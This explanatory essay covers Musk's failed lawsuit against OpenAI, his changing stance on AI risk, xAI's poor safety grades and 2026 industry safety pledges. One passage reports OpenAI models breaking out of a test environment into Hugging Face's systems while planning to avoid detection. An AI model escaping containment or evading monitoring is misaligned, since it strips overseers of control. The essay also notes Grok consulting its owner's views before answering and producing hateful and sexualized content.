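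The verdict is not surprising given the dates in the table. By the end of 2020, Musk knew about the company and Microsoft's money, and he had complained about both openness and control. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. OpenAI's lawyers had told them that the donations came without conditions, and no court has decided whether that is true.

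Musk said right after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his reason, that the case set "a precedent to loot charities". The verdict doesn't really set that precedent, since it concerns only how long a donor can wait to sue. It is unclear whether he has filed. The Decoder's headline describes him as appealing, but the article reports only that he planned to. A losing side often has to wait until the whole case is over before appealing, and the judge had set aside other claims, including antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, for a second phase.

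An appeal would be difficult, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when. If the Ninth Circuit heard the case, OpenAI could again argue that Musk lost his right to sue when he gave through intermediaries.

Another trial between the two sides, due in March 2027 in Fort Worth, Texas, concerns antitrust claims rather than the donations. Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the market for AI chatbots, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

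## How did Musk go from funding AI safety to founding xAI?

Musk has warned since 2014 that AI could wipe out humanity, and he repeated the warning in October 2026. His proposed response has changed much more. He began by asking for caution and regulation, then helped pay for a nonprofit rival to Google, and in 2023 founded xAI to build frontier AI himself. He argues that nobody can stop AI from coming, so people worried about it do better to help build it. That argument is reasonable for a company that is more careful than its competitors, but xAI has so far been less careful than most of them.

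### Early warnings and the worry about Google

In August 2014, Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. On October 24, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He compared AI developers to the man in old stories who summons a demon, sure that his holy water will control it. He also said he was "increasingly inclined" to want regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level, as CSER reported.

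Musk had invested in AI companies, including Vicarious, before he made his first safety grant. He said he had invested to keep "an eye on what's going on" and didn't expect a commercial product, Silicon UK reported. So he already thought that someone worried about AI should get close to the technology.

Musk worried most about Google, which had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in early 2014. According to Roytburg (2026), Musk says Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines, and at the 2026 OpenAI trial Musk traced the nonprofit's origin to Page.

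The argument for a rival lab is that whoever builds AGI first may get to decide what it is for. If that is one company whose leaders don't take the danger seriously, nobody outside can correct them. A second lab that shares its work and has no shareholders would at least break the monopoly. But it also starts a race, which leaves competitors less time for safety work. This is roughly what happened when Google rushed out its own chatbot within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

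By December 2015, less than a year after committing $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, Musk had gone from urging caution to helping build AGI. Founding xAI was therefore a smaller change than it looks, although this time he controlled the laboratory.

Musk meanwhile kept asking for AI regulation. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization and that governments should regulate it before something went wrong.

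### The pause letter and the new company

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Musk signed it (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on March 9, about two weeks before the letter came out.

Musk may have signed the pause letter to give xAI time to catch up, but the suspicious timing doesn't prove it. xAI had nothing close to GPT-4, so the pause would have stopped OpenAI and left xAI free to work. However, the letter had little chance of stopping anyone, which makes it a poor competitive tactic. Thousands of people without an AI company also signed, including Stuart Russell, whose research Musk's money had supported in 2015.

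Musk announced xAI in July 2023, with the aim of understanding "the true nature of the universe". It was a for-profit benefit corporation, a legal form that commits directors to consider the public good as well as shareholders. In September, after a closed meeting with US senators, he told reporters that AI needed a referee.

In March 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. That August he wrote on X that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, follow them, and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill would have covered xAI as well as its competitors, so Musk's support for it is some of the best evidence that his concern was sincere while he was running an AI company.

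### What he has said in 2026

On the first day of his testimony against OpenAI, in April, Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all". The next day OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and, when asked, agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He added that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one.

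The trial didn't go much deeper into AI risk. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. Russell testified as an expert for Musk, but the judge barred him from discussing catastrophe or human extinction, according to The Mendocino Voice.

By July Musk sounded more resigned. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he told the editor of The Economist his "philosophical conclusion" was now to look on the bright side. He said that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI, and that one could "be sad about it or join the club". He expected AI to pass human intelligence in about five years and thought it unlikely that people would still be in charge in ten. In *马斯克最新访谈*, 赵 reports that when the interviewer asked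 whether he would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of killing him, Musk said he would, and that all anyone could do was make the bad outcome less likely.

The rocket comparison leaves out the main moral difficulty, which is consent. A rocket passenger accepts the risk for himself, but a company building dangerous AI imposes risk on people who never agreed to it.

Musk's tone changed again in September. OpenAI had disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk cited this attack as a reason for alarm and noted that the AI agents had planned how to avoid detection. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The danger of AI is very significant at this point."

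Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Musk responded, "Dario is right." News stories, including *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), reported this as support for a slowdown. But Musk then explained that he agreed about the danger and was not endorsing Amodei's whole plan, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻, 2026).

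In the same appearance he mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they wanted. The joke applies to him too, since his own estimate was at least as high and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had been preparing its own share offering that spring. Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026) reports that he called AI a possible existential threat again in October, in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson.

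### Does the case for building hold up?

Musk's case has three parts, and each depends on the one before.

Musk told The Economist that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. He surely couldn't alone, but he runs one of the few companies that could slow it together. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to give independent evaluators the same access Anthropic had offered. Musk backed away from the chance to help find out whether a slowdown was possible. AI looks more inevitable when the people building it decline to try slowing down, though he may have been right that the attempt would fail, since President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China.

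One argument for founding xAI is that someone careful should be at the frontier, because a developer with a leading model can study its dangers directly and has more say over industry rules. TechRadar's *‘The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation’* quotes Musk making this point in court: "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe." Safety researchers commonly object that each new competitor speeds up the race. OpenAI's founders used much the same reasoning about Google, so the case for a careful developer can justify any number of new laboratories. It only works for one that is clearly safer than the companies it is racing.

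In August 2026, Musk reportedly told employees at Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody will be able to control AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

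A better reading of the remark is that parents can't control an adult child, but they can influence what kind of adult the child becomes. If AI is similar, the first developer could matter a great deal, because it would choose the system's values before losing control. On this view, xAI's safety depends almost entirely on whether it has chosen good values and knows how to instill them.

In an April 2023 television interview, Musk argued that a truth-seeking AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

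The writer Scott Alexander criticized this plan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that July. He argued that an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them, just as biologists find mice interesting and kill millions of them. A curious AI might keep a few humans for study, or lose interest once it had learned what it wanted to know. He also argued that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI system a goal. A company that could reliably make an AI curious could presumably make it care about people directly, which would be safer.

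Grok, xAI's chatbot, also shows how hard truth-seeking is in practice. In July 2025, users found that its newest version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought, and changed the model's instructions. The fault was fixable, but checking an owner's opinions before answering is close to the opposite of the truth-seeking Musk described.

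### xAI's safety record

Grok has had three especially serious failures:

- In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to its instructions.
- In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and again blamed a change to its instructions.
- Around the start of 2026, users got it to produce sexualized images of real women and of children on X, Musk's social network. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

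None of these incidents came close to the catastrophe Musk fears. But the first two happened after someone changed the chatbot's instructions without catching the effects, and a company that can't reliably check such changes is not ready to control a far more capable system.

Researchers at other companies also criticized xAI's release practices. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its approach "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Both worked for competitors, but their employers usually published such reports. xAI published a safety report for Grok 4 the following month.

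xAI's safety framework was also late. The company released a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August. To guard against loss of control, the August version required a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

In July 2026, the expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F, down from a D six months earlier. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh among nine companies.

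| Area | xAI | Best grade of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | F | B- |
| Safety framework | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | B+ |

The panel found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. It also found that nothing in the framework required dangerous test results to affect the decision to release a model.

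xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so the grades may miss some of its safety work. The panel also gave low grades for existential safety across the industry. Six of the nine companies failed, and even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+. But strict grading is a weaker explanation for xAI's F on current harms, because the only other company to get one was the French company Mistral. The panel is also hard to dismiss as hostile to Musk, since one of its seven members, Russell, had testified for his side a few months earlier, though the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

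xAI also gave up its benefit corporation status by May 2024, while Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI was still pending. The public learned of it more than a year later, when CNBC found the change in Nevada records. xAI had never taken charitable donations, so dropping the status isn't the same as what Musk accuses OpenAI of doing. However, it removed the main legal sign that xAI would weigh anything besides profit. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so it now has the kind of formal commitment that xAI dropped.

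xAI merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Musk's AI laboratory is now a division of his rocket company.

### New promises

Musk's main safety proposal in 2026 is that AI companies should test each other's models for a week or two before release. He suggested this in the July interview and said the companies should also hold a call every few weeks about safety problems, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Musk thinks the government should step in only if a company ignores a problem that others have found, because officials rarely understand the technology well enough to judge a model.

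李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* describes the details Musk added in September. Each company would open its model to the others' test programs, since developers stop noticing their own mistakes. Test logs would show whether a competitor had tried to copy the model. Musk compared the arrangement to Hollywood's film ratings, which the studios introduced partly to avoid government censorship. He acknowledged that Congress might eventually need to create a regulator.

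The proposal has merit because competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults. But they also have reasons to exaggerate faults and delay each other, or to go easy on each other and avoid trouble. The proposal is also a clear retreat from Musk's position in 2014 and 2017, when he wanted governments to act early. xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others share information about threats. The forum's members don't show each other unreleased models, so Musk's proposal goes further. But xAI could join the forum, or offer a competitor early access to the next Grok, without waiting for anyone's agreement.

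xAI did sign a White House accord on September 29 along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Its four points centered on independent audits and internal controls, and the headline of Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives a fair idea of its legal force.

In December the six companies agreed on dates, with SpaceX now in place of xAI. By December 31 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have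 no deadline for finishing their work.

An internal safety team is not new for most of the six, but it could be the most important item on the list for xAI, given what the panel found in July.

### Fear, control or rivalry?

The most charitable explanation of Musk's path is that he has had one fear all along and tried different ways of dealing with it. He began warning about AI when he had no AI company to promote, which supports this explanation. His support for SB 1047 and his admission under oath that xAI's for-profit form carries a safety risk also support it, since the admission helped OpenAI's lawyer more than him. The main evidence against it is xAI's record, because someone who sees a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, and has the money to hire almost any researcher, would be expected to build a strong safety team early.

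Another explanation is that he wants to be in charge. In 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit company in which Musk would have held a majority stake and almost complete control. He could have appointed four of the 12 board members, and the other three founders one each. Musk told the jury that his share would have shrunk quickly as investors joined. According to the court order on FindLaw, Greg Brockman asked in his private notes, "Is he the 'glorious leader' that I would pick?" Musk left after the plan collapsed, and later founded xAI, which he controlled.

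OpenAI offers a third explanation, that Musk is using the language of safety to attack a competitor. Bloomberg reports its claim that the real aim of his lawsuit was to undercut a rival to xAI. The changes he asked the court to force on OpenAI would have helped xAI. His loyalties were already divided in 2017, when he helped recruit OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla while on OpenAI's board. He also told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with approaching OpenAI's staff. But rivalry can't explain why he warned about AI in 2014 or paid for other people's safety research in 2015. It also fits badly with his support for SB 1047, which would have regulated xAI too.

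Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. Fear of AI, a wish for control or a competitive motive could each have led Musk to sign the pause letter, sue OpenAI, or propose that rivals open their models to each other before release. Fear and a wish for control also go together easily, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and who trusts his own judgment far more than other people's, will want to run the project himself. That combination probably explains the most, including the early gifts, the break with OpenAI and the founding of xAI. It may even explain the thin safety team, if Musk believes that having him in charge is the main safeguard.
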